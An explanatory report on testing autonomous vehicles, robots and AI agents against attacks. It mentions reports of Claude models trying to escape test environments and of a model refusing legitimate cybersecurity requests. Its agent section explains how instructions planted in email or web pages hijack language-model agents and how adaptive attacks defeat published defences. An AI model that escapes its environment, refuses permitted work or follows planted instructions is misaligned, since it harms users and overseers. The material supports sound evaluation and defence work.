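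Roberts concludes that short delays have little effect, and the share of completed runs stayed at about 51%. But collisions appear to have quadrupled to 20%. The comparison is uncertain because the outcomes without an attack add up to only 89.8%, while those for the shortest delay add up to 100%. If the missing tenth were all collisions, the baseline would be about 15%, and 100 runs could not reliably distinguish that from 20%. The shuttle's software was still in development, and it performed poorly even without an attack.

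### Simulators, tracks and photographs

Simulation lets evaluators repeat dangerous runs hundreds of times, but it may misrepresent light, camera noise or the way a vehicle handles. Track tests include these effects but allow fewer runs and use milder conditions. The production-car tests, for example, took place on sunny afternoons at 5 mph. Evaluators can combine the two methods, as in the 2023 study, by filming real signs and simulating only the driving. They can then use a few track runs to check whether the simulator's worst cases also occur in a real vehicle. Roberts saw a real shuttle behave in a way similar to that caused by the one-metre error, and someone had to apply the emergency brake by hand.

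A test with physical objects can still be a component test. Burbano and colleagues printed their signs, placed them in front of a small robotic car and photographed the scene through its camera. The share of photographs that led to a wrong order to proceed rose from 4% to 88% with a sign on the vehicle ahead and to 93% with one beside the route. These figures don't measure how often a drive would end in a crash. Samarakoon and colleagues likewise photographed a real workspace but never moved the robot arm.

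*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports a system-level test on a real robot arm, which attempted each of two tasks 50 times with a printed patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. An approximate 95% interval for the drop on the first task is 45 to 75 percentage points, so 50 trials per condition were enough to establish a large effect but not its exact size.

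Camera position also matters in such tests. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that an adversarial object reduced robots' success by 14% to 19% when one camera could see it and by 31% to 40% when three could. Extra cameras therefore don't protect a robot if they all see the same object. A test in which only one camera can see the object would understate the danger.

### What 300 failed attacks can prove

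Suppose an attack fails in all 300 of 300 independent trials. Its true success rate *p* need not be zero. The chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If the true rate were any higher, a run of 300 failures would have less than a 5% chance of happening. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. Small tests leave much more room for doubt:

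| Trials, all failed | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

In 28 of the set-ups, the stickers failed to fool a production car in all three runs, but three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not do the 30 or more runs per set-up that a proper statistical test might need, and note that earlier studies had tried each attack only once.

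The average over all set-ups also obscures how vulnerable one car model was. Both successful attacks used stickers on stop signs, and both worked on that model in three out of three runs. An attacker targeting that car would choose one of these attacks, so evaluators should report the worst result beside the average.

The trials also have to be independent. Samarakoon and colleagues ran 5,670 trials, ten for each of 567 combinations of model, scene, command and note. They set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the repeats may add little information. If 300 trials consist of ten nearly identical runs in each of 30 situations, the bound could be closer to 10% than to 1%.

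Even if a 1% bound on an attacker's chance of success is correct, it applies only to a single attempt. An attacker who has a 1% chance each time and makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Software agents are especially exposed because attacks on them are so easy to repeat.

### Why an adaptive attack breaks the inference

The test estimates how often the sampled attacks work, and the calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble them. An adaptive attack violates this assumption because the attacker knows the defence and looks for an attack that works better against it than the sampled ones.

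In the 2023 stop-sign study, Wang and colleagues redesigned the published stickers to work against the whole car after the originals had failed. Earlier designers had given equal weight to every apparent size of the sign over a wide range. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the distances between where the detector first finds a sign and where the car has to brake, and they weighted each size by how often the camera would see it during an approach. The attacker did not need to know the tracker's exact settings.

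| Attack and detector | Signs missed, all distances | Signs missed, critical distances | Runs over the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 0% → 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 0% → 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 0% → 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

In the last case, the original sticker failed in all ten runs at 35 mph, which gives an upper bound of 26% on its success rate. That bound may well have been correct for the original sticker, but it did not apply to the redesigned one, which succeeded in all ten of its runs.

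A car's brakes can also affect whether the attack succeeds. At 35 mph, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop, and one that brakes at 3.4 needs about 36. The car with gentler brakes must recognise the sign from further away, where the stickers work best. With two of the tracker settings, the original sticker succeeded in 20% and 50% of runs under gentle braking, and in none under hard braking. The redesigned sticker succeeded in at least 90% of runs with both settings, under both gentle and hard braking.

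Defences need the same scrutiny. Teymoorianfard and colleagues clean up the corrupted text before it reaches the driving model, which cuts the success rate of one attack on its stated reasoning from 84% to 43%. They say that this does not address adaptive attacks, so the 43% applies to an attacker who does not adjust to the defence.

A better test has two phases. In the first, skilled attackers who know the defence search for the strongest attack they can find within an agreed budget. In the second, the evaluators fix that attack and run it in fresh trials. Fresh trials are needed because an attack can be fitted too closely to the scenes used to develop it. When Burbano and colleagues optimised a sign for each individual landing image, it worked on 84% of those images but on only 48% of new ones. Signs optimised for many images at once worked on 73% of those images and 71% of new ones. With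 a two-phase test, the 300-trial bound applies to the best attack the attackers found, and the report should state what they knew and how long they searched.

### What a formal guarantee covers

A formal robustness guarantee is a mathematical proof that a component's output stays the same for every change to its input within a stated limit, so it can cover attacks that nobody has tried. If *f*(*x*) is the output for image *x* and *S*(*x*) is the set of permitted altered versions of that image, the proof shows that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in *S*(*x*).

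A very simple stop-sign detector shows how to prove that small pixel changes can't hide a sign. The detector multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the total can change by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the total is 2 and that sum is 50, no attack with ε below 0.04 can make the detector miss the sign. Neural networks need more complicated bounds, but the principle is the same.

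A sticker changes a few pixels a lot, so the limit must be on its size. Suppose a detector cuts the image into 100 strips, classifies each separately and takes a vote. If a sticker of a given size can touch at most 15 strips, it can change at most 15 votes and reduce the winner's lead by at most 30. A result of 70 to 30 therefore survives every sticker of that size, whatever its pattern. Burbano and colleagues suggest that similar proofs could work against misleading signs, which also occupy a limited part of the image, but leave this to future work.

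An adaptive attacker cannot defeat such a proof within its limit but can go outside that limit with a bigger sticker, a second sticker or a false radio message. The proof guarantees only that the detector's answer will not change within the limit, so a detector that misreads the clean sign will keep misreading it. Each proof applies to one image, so engineers still have to estimate from a sample how many images on a real road would qualify for such a proof.

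A guarantee about a component extends to the whole car only under further assumptions. With the Apollo setting, proving that the detector finds the stop sign in four consecutive images would be enough to show that tracking starts. The tracker could still lose the sign after six misses in a row, and whether the car stops in time would depend on its speed, its brakes and the road surface.

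## Testing AI agents for hijacking

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a person's requests using tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a command line. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can try to redirect it. In the form of prompt injection that matters most for agents, the attacker plants instructions in an email, file or web page rather than addressing the agent directly. If the agent follows these instructions, the attacker has hijacked it.

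### Why planted text can work

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The agent's software sends the model the developer's rules, the user's request and a description of the tools. The model responds with a command to fetch the messages, and the software runs it and adds the messages to the model's input. The model then chooses its next step from everything in that input. If an attacker has put instructions in one of the messages and the model follows them, its next command serves the attacker, and the software runs that command with the user's access rights.

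An AI agent's rules, the user's request and the messages the agent reads all reach the model as one sequence of text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, traces hijacking to this lack of separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to ignore instructions inside them. But the markers are text too, and training makes the model likely, though not certain, to ignore those instructions.

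The user may see no sign of the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

Evaluators of AI agents depend mostly on experiments because an attacker can word an instruction in endless ways. Stickers, by contrast, have a maximum size, so it is feasible to prove a result that covers every possible sticker.

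### What to measure

Evaluators need at least five measures:

- task success without attack: the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes;
- task success under attack: the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the user asked and nothing for the attacker;
- attack success rate: the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted;
- success after repeated attempts: the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts works;
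- harm-weighted success: the attack success rate with each success weighted by the damage it would do.

Task success under attack and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because a confused agent may complete neither task.

Sending another email costs almost nothing and, as with fake road signs, one success is enough. Over *k* independent attempts with success rate *p*, the chance of at least one success is

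1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success (*p*), the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An agent that resists 95% of attacks will therefore probably be hijacked by someone who can send it 20 emails.

Real attempts are not independent in this way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which strong attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%, but at least one of 20 attempts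 succeeds in only 44% of scenarios, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%.

Evaluators should measure the success rate of repeated attempts directly rather than calculate it from the rate for a single attempt. When CAISI ran each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas a formula that treats attempts as independent would have predicted almost 100%. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the next attempt.

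The five attacks also differed greatly in the harm they could do. One made the agent send an innocuous email to a stranger. Another made it send out the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting success separately for each task, because the average of 57% hid large differences. A made-up example with two agents shows why:

| | Sends harmless email (harm 1) | Leaks files (harm 100) | Average success | Expected harm, both attacks |
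|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 |
| Agent B | 40% | 10% | 25% | 0.4 + 10 = 10.4 |

Attackers succeed about half as often against agent B, but they do nearly twice as much harm. The weights are judgements, like the impact ratings in a risk assessment, so evaluators should publish them with the result.

### AgentDojo and the US government's evaluation

Many later evaluations build on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, and gives the agent tools for each. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker tasks. Pairing each user task with every attacker task in the same environment produces 629 test cases. A program checks the result of each test, for example whether money has left the account. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because a planted instruction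 that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge.

The best models of the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of cases in the Slack environment, where the attacker controlled much of the text the agent read. One travel attack, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email personal information to someone else, never succeeded. The agent often did only one of the two, which was scored as a failed attack even though the user would still have been harmed.

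CAISI used AgentDojo to test the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model resisted the known attacks well. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tried them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest old one. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, even though they weren't designed for them.

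### Public competitions

Competitions bring in many more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 scenarios. They succeeded more than 62,000 times and found successful attacks on every model. Planted text had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct conversation with the agent.

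Even this competition's overall success rate depends on the denominator. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the published average is 12.7%. The organisers divided by user sessions, and a session could presumably include several attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a later competition that focused on planted text. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

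The researchers consider these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers often would not. But the rates also average over beginners, experts and exploratory attempts. A small number of skilled participants influenced the results disproportionately, and an expert who attacks one agent for a week could do much better than the average. The rates are more useful for comparing models within the competition than for predicting how often attacks succeed elsewhere.

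### Published defences against adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. A program or a person proposed an attack, observed the result and kept revising the most promising versions. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

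Two of the defences repeat or mark trusted text so that the model focuses more on it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive attack 96%. Separate programs that screen text for attacks did little better. The adaptive attack beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

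These results do not show how often ordinary criminals would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers had ample computing power and, in the tests of screening programs, let them see how confident the program was in each decision. A company can hide that information and limit the number of attempts. The researchers also accept that screening programs stop some unsophisticated attacks. The study does refute the original evidence for strong protection, which came from tests that had not given attackers a serious chance to adapt.

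People still had an advantage over automated attacks. In a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in an online competition collectively succeeded every time. The competition had over 500 participants, so the 100% rate does not measure what one person could do.

### Results from 2026

Newer models do much better on at least some of these tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in July. According to TechFeed, the test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a screen.

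| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published these figures for its own models, but it developed the test with Gray Swan and the US and British government institutes. Developers also received the competition attacks that had worked on their models, so training on those attacks may partly explain a good score on similar ones.

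In late 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker with independent evaluations. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), was at the other end, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A buyer's choice of model can therefore greatly affect the risk of hijacking, even if nobody can say exactly which of the best models is safest.

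Attack success also depends on the kind of work the agent is doing. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a graphical screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. The article also notes that OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

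### Why scores from different tests are not comparable

Opus 4.5 has at least five published scores:

| Measure | Result for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts in the public competition | 0.5% |
| Competition scenarios with at least one successful attack | 35% |
| Successful replays of attacks that had beaten some model | 2.5% |
| Strong attacks in an earlier Gray Swan test, one attempt | 4.7% |
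| Same test, 100 attempts | 63% |

All five figures could be correct, because the tests used different attacks, scenarios and numbers of attempts, and divided by different totals. The competition also required most attacks to stay hidden from the user, a requirement AgentDojo doesn't have. For the same reasons, the 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon don't show that Opus 5 is safer, even though both tests allowed 15 attempts.

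OpenAI's figures are in another format. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a robustness score of 97.13% against planted instructions. Subtracting this from 100% gives 2.87%, but that figure can't be added to the Opus 5 table as an attack success rate, because the attacks may have been weaker or stronger and the score may allow only one attempt.

Two tests with the same name may also differ. The original AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, had 629 cases, while *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with over 900. Meanwhile, CAISI had corrected errors in the original scenarios and added attacker tasks, such as running a malicious program. Reports of a score should therefore include the test's version number as well as its name. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*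 (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of standardised trust evaluation as a recurring gap across several engineering fields.

### How a fixed test ages

A test with a fixed set of attacks becomes easier as developers learn to block them. In 2025, Gray Swan turned the attacks from its first competition into a test, and most models broke nearly all of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. By 2026, according to the unofficial summary *Prompt Injection Robustness*, attacks on Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a success rate of 0.1% at one attempt and close to zero at 100 in a version with 19 scenarios. TechFeed reports that the new test replaced this one because Claude models had almost reached the best possible score. When scores are that high, a test can no longer distinguish good models from better ones, and it is weak evidence of how they would handle attacks invented since.

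Attacks collected from weak models are an especially poor test of strong ones. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. An evaluator who tests a strong model with attacks collected from a weaker open model may therefore find that none succeed, even though the strong model is vulnerable to other attacks.

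A larger collection of attacks may not be more varied. In the same competition, one participant contributed 63 successful, nearly identical attacks across 21 scenarios. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more recorded attacks left agents easier to hijack. Evaluators should count distinct methods of attack as well as successes.

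One remedy is to repeat the competition with new scenarios. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's competition on planted text has run several times, most recently in August 2026, and a new bug bounty pays people to attack agents in the software that customers use. Another remedy is to make the scenarios more like real work. *FrontierBreach*, a test from the security company PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known test with any successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, although Gray Swan's tracker lists an attack success rate of 2.5% for that model.

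### How refusing work can look like security

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. An incompetent agent can also score well. Debenedetti and colleagues found that less capable models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they had accepted the planted instruction.

AgentDojo lets evaluators partly correct for an agent's ability by giving it the attacker's task directly and seeing whether it can do it. Suppose a capable agent completes 90% of these tasks when asked directly and 4% when an attacker plants them, while a weak agent completes 40% and 2%. The weak agent has half the attack success rate, but it is slightly easier to hijack relative to its abilities. Its attack success rate is 5% of its direct completion rate (2/40), compared with about 4.4% (4/90) for the capable agent.

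Defences can have the same effect. In the AgentDojo experiments, a program that screened for attacks raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Anthropic reports a related trade-off in its system card for Sonnet 5. In a set of cybersecurity cases, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. Those requests came from users, not planted text, but evaluators of hijacking need to check for the same problem.

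Ordinary tasks must also include instructions that the agent should follow. For example, a user may ask an agent to install a program by following its documentation, and an agent that ignores all instructions in files cannot do that. *StepGuard* (2026), a study of screening programs, used a newer test called AgentDyn that includes helpful instructions from third parties. In such a test, a defence that makes the agent distrust all third-party instructions lowers its task success rate.

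### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Since attackers will sometimes fool the model, defenders can limit the damage this does. An agent that can read email but not send it cannot email the user's files to a stranger, even when an attacker has fooled the model. In the earlier example, removing the ability to share files would reduce the expected harm from 5.9 to 0.9 for agent A and from 10.4 to 0.4 for agent B, without making either model harder to fool.

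This is the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs for its task. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among the measures organisations already apply to agents. Dziemian and colleagues also call for limits on the system as a whole, because the same attacks worked on models from several companies.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple defense in which the agent chose the tools it needed before reading any untrusted text and could not use any others. The attack success rate against GPT-4o fell to 7.5%. The method doesn't work when the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need. In 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attacker's.

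A more selective approach is for the software to label data from untrusted sources and block sensitive actions that depend on it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses this method, called information-flow control, to rule out prompt injection by design. The protection depends on the labels and the rules about which actions to block, so testers should attack those as well as the model.

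Restricting permissions cannot prevent harm from actions the agent's job requires. An email assistant must be able to mark messages as read, which is all the attacker needed to hide the contract deadline. A travel agent must be able to recommend hotels, and an instruction planted in one listing could make it recommend that hotel every time. The model's own resistance to hijacking still matters for such actions. An evaluator should therefore report both how often attackers hijack the agent and the worst a fully hijacked agent could do with its permissions.

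Those permissions matter even without an outside attacker, because agents also left their authorised scope on their own in 2026. A hijacking rate does not capture this behaviour. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude models tried to escape their closed test environments in up to 32% of scenarios in Anthropic's tests.

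## Measuring lost function and recovery

An attack success rate measures how often attackers breach a system, but not what happens afterward. Suppose attackers breach delivery robot A in 1% of attempts and robot B in 5%. After a breach, robot A stands idle for a day until a technician arrives, while robot B restores its own software in ten minutes. The expected idle time per attempt is 0.01 × 1,440 = 14.4 minutes for robot A and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes for robot B. If both robots stop safely, an owner who mainly needs deliveries has good reason to prefer robot B, even though attackers breach it five times as often.

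This reasoning applies only to harm that recovery can limit. If the attackers want the robots' camera footage, robot B is the worse choice, because restoring its software doesn't bring the footage back.

### Robustness, resilience and failing safely

A robust system loses little function under attack. A resilient system may lose more, but it keeps working to some degree and recovers. A fail-safe system moves to a state where it can do little harm, even if it cannot then resume its task.

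A car that receives counterfeit satellite signals is robust if it compares them with its camera images and stays in its lane throughout. It is resilient if it drifts briefly, discards the false signals and drives on. If it pulls over and waits for a tow truck, it has failed safely but has not recovered.

Researchers define resilience differently. *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* (2020) treats robustness as one part of resilience, alongside redundancy and resourcefulness. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) defines cyber resilience as the ability to absorb, recover from and adapt to attacks. Under either definition, fail-safe behaviour needs its own test, because a system that recovers quickly can still do serious damage before it recovers.

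### The performance curve

To draw a performance curve, evaluators choose something the system is supposed to deliver, such as parcels per hour. They record it before, during and after an attack and divide it by the value in a matching run without an attack. Four measures describe the result:

- depth of loss: the largest drop below normal;
- time to detection: the time from the start of the attack until the system or its operator recognises it;
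- time to recovery: the time from the start of the attack until function returns to a stated level and stays there;
- normalised area under the curve (*R*): the total function delivered in the attacked run, divided by the total in the normal run.

If *F*(*t*) is function under attack and *F*₀(*t*) is function in the normal run, then over a run of length *T*

*R* = ∫₀ᵀ *F*(*t*) d*t* / ∫₀ᵀ *F*₀(*t*) d*t*.

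Here is the calculation for a one-hour run in which the attack starts after 10 minutes and normal function is 100% throughout:

| Minutes | Function | Minutes of full function delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 100% | 10 |
| 10–30 | 40% | 8 |
| 30–40 | steady rise from 40% to 90% | 6.5 |
| 40–60 | 90% | 18 |
| Total | | 42.5 |

The system delivered 42.5 of a possible 60 minutes, so *R* = 42.5/60 ≈ 0.71. Its depth of loss was 60 percentage points. The time to recovery depends on the level required. Function reached 80% after 28 minutes and 90% after 30, but it didn't return to 95% within the hour.

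Time to detection doesn't appear on the curve, so testers have to log it separately and account for attacks that go undetected. If a system detects eight of ten attacks after one minute and misses the other two for the whole hour, the average for the detected attacks is one minute. Counting the missed attacks at 60 minutes each raises the average to 12.8 minutes, which is a minimum because those attacks were still undetected when the hour ended.

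### Two systems with the same score

A system that stops completely for 17.5 minutes and works perfectly for the rest of the hour also delivers 42.5 minutes of full function and scores 0.71. If both systems are delivery robots on a pavement, the one that stops is probably safer, because a robot working at 40% may be bumping into people. A drone that stops completely in flight could crash, while 40% of normal function might be enough to land. The score is the same for robots and drones because the formula has no term for the danger of stopping.

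The length of the run can also decide which system looks better. Suppose the complete stop begins at minute 10, like the partial loss, and each system then stays at the level it reached by the end of the hour:

| Period measured | *R*, partial loss | *R*, complete stop |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 minutes | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 60 minutes | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 120 minutes | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Evaluators should fix the measurement period before seeing the data, because someone who chose it afterward could make either system look better. They should base the period on how long the task lasts and keep recording until function has settled.

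### Trucks under simulated malware

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and their partners built a test bed to draw these curves for military vehicles. They connected electronic control units from a Toyota security kit to a truck simulated in a game engine. Software between the two could alter, block or add messages, so an attack on a control unit changed how the simulated truck drove.

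In a case study, Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*, simulated malware that stopped a truck's cooling fan from switching off. The fan used about 50 horsepower and reduced the torque available to the wheels by roughly a quarter. Defensive software watched the coolant temperature, waited to make sure the change was not a brief anomaly, and then reinstalled the fan controller's software. The team ran the attack at two different times in an 800-second drive and used fuel efficiency as the measure of function:

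| | Early attack | Late attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack starts | 283 s | 619 s |
| Effect becomes visible | 307 s | 669 s |
| Recovery begins | 408 s | 774 s |
| Area lost while the curves differ | 10.76% | 11.42% |

Recovery began 101 and 105 seconds after the effect became visible, but the effect took 24 seconds to appear in one run and 50 in the other. A likely reason for the delay is that a fan stuck on makes no difference until it should have switched off. Timing from the first visible loss would leave out this delay.

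Waiting before the reset prolongs the loss of function, but it also prevents needless resets, each of which takes the fan controller offline for 20 seconds. An evaluator who reports time to detection should therefore also report false alarms.

The area loss in this study covers only the part of the drive where the two curves differed. If that part had lasted 150 seconds, a loss of 10.76% would be about 2% over the full 800-second drive, and *R* would rise from 0.89 to 0.98. The late run also ended 26 seconds after recovery began, which left little time to check whether function fully returned.

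### Separating the attack from the defence

An area score combines the strength of the attack with the strength of the defence. Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, try to separate them. They use the word "bonware" for all the physical and digital features that help a vehicle resist and recover. With normal function set to 1, their basic model is

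d*F*/d*t* = *B*(1 − *F*) − *MF*.

Malware of strength *M* reduces function in proportion to how much is left, and bonware of strength *B* restores it in proportion to how much is missing. If both strengths stay constant, function settles where the two effects balance, at

*F* = *B*/(*M* + *B*).

With *M* at 0.01 per second and *B* at 0.04, function settles at 80%, and the distance from that level halves about every 14 seconds. Doubling *B* raises the level to 89%. The researchers can also estimate when the malware starts to have an effect and when recovery begins. An area score does not show these two delays.

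For the fan attack, Ellis and colleagues fitted a version of the model in which malware acts until recovery begins and bonware acts only afterwards. They estimated *M* at 0.008 in both runs and *B* at 0.048 and 0.046. The agreement suggests that the timing of the attack mattered little, though two runs of one attack are not much evidence.

Weisman, Kott and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience*, report a much larger set of experiments. The 2023 version of the paper lists 30 runs for each combination of three trucks, five terrains, four cargo weights, and four conditions (three attacks and a baseline), or 7,200 runs in all. Heavier cargo lowered *R* when the attack on the engine controller affected the score, but the fan attack generally did more harm when the cargo was lighter. A single resilience score for the truck would therefore be misleading.

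A third attack made the truck appear to be tilting dangerously. The truck responded by entering a "limp home" mode with fewer gears, so the attacker used a safety feature to slow it down. Testers should check both whether a fail-safe response works and how easily an attacker can trigger it.

Ellis and colleagues conclude that *R* is a valid measure because it varied in the ways they expected. That supports using it to compare set-ups on the same test bed, but doesn't establish how a real truck would perform. They planned to repeat the experiments on a real military vehicle. The attacks also followed a script, whereas a real attacker could wait for the reset and attack again.

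Readers should treat the fitted strengths with even more caution. Weisman, Kott and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience*, generated ten artificial runs from known values and tried to recover those values from the average curve. The fitted curve matched the general trend well, but the estimate of how quickly the bonware grew stronger was about 0.557, when the true value was 0.0045. Very different combinations of attack and defence can produce almost the same curve. A buyer should not choose between two defences on *B* alone unless the testers have shown that they can estimate it accurately from their data.

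### Measures for other vehicles and robots

Car makers had few resilience measures to choose from when Pasalic and Retteli (2024) wrote *Transferring Resilience Metrics*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. They examined ten papers containing 244 metrics from several fields. The automotive metrics they describe, such as false-positive rate and accuracy, measure how well a detector classifies attacks. They don't measure whether the car can still perform functions such as braking after an attack is detected.

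The students Pasalic and Retteli adapted the Health Index, a measure used for other cyber-physical systems, and tested it by injecting attacks into simulated vehicle models. They compared a model without protection, one that isolates compromised parts, and one with triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a component vote on the output. The redundant design did best. However, the simulation assumed perfect detection and had no recovery mechanism, so it could not test detection or recovery, which are among the things that matter most after a real breach. Voting also works only while most copies are sound, which is harder to ensure when they are identical. Pasalic and Retteli conclude that measures from one field can be used in another but may need substantial changes, and that the Health Index misses vital attributes of the protections.

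Deception needs to be measured over time because each false reading may look harmless. A spoofed tracker that drifts by 20 centimetres per second, for example, is 12 metres off after a minute. In *Measuring robustness and resilience against counters on autonomous platforms*, Sierchio, Bookman and colleagues (2021) concentrate on metrics that follow such a process over time. They apply the same metrics to target tracking, autonomous control and automatic target recognition, and intend them to be easy to interpret. Using the same metrics for several tasks makes reporting more consistent, but a 10% loss in tracking and a 10% loss in steering can still have very different consequences.

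Some recent tests measure the loss of function but stop before any recovery. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), each run had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. The normal driving gives each run its own baseline, but because the run ends with the attack, the results don't show whether the car would have recovered a second later or not at all.

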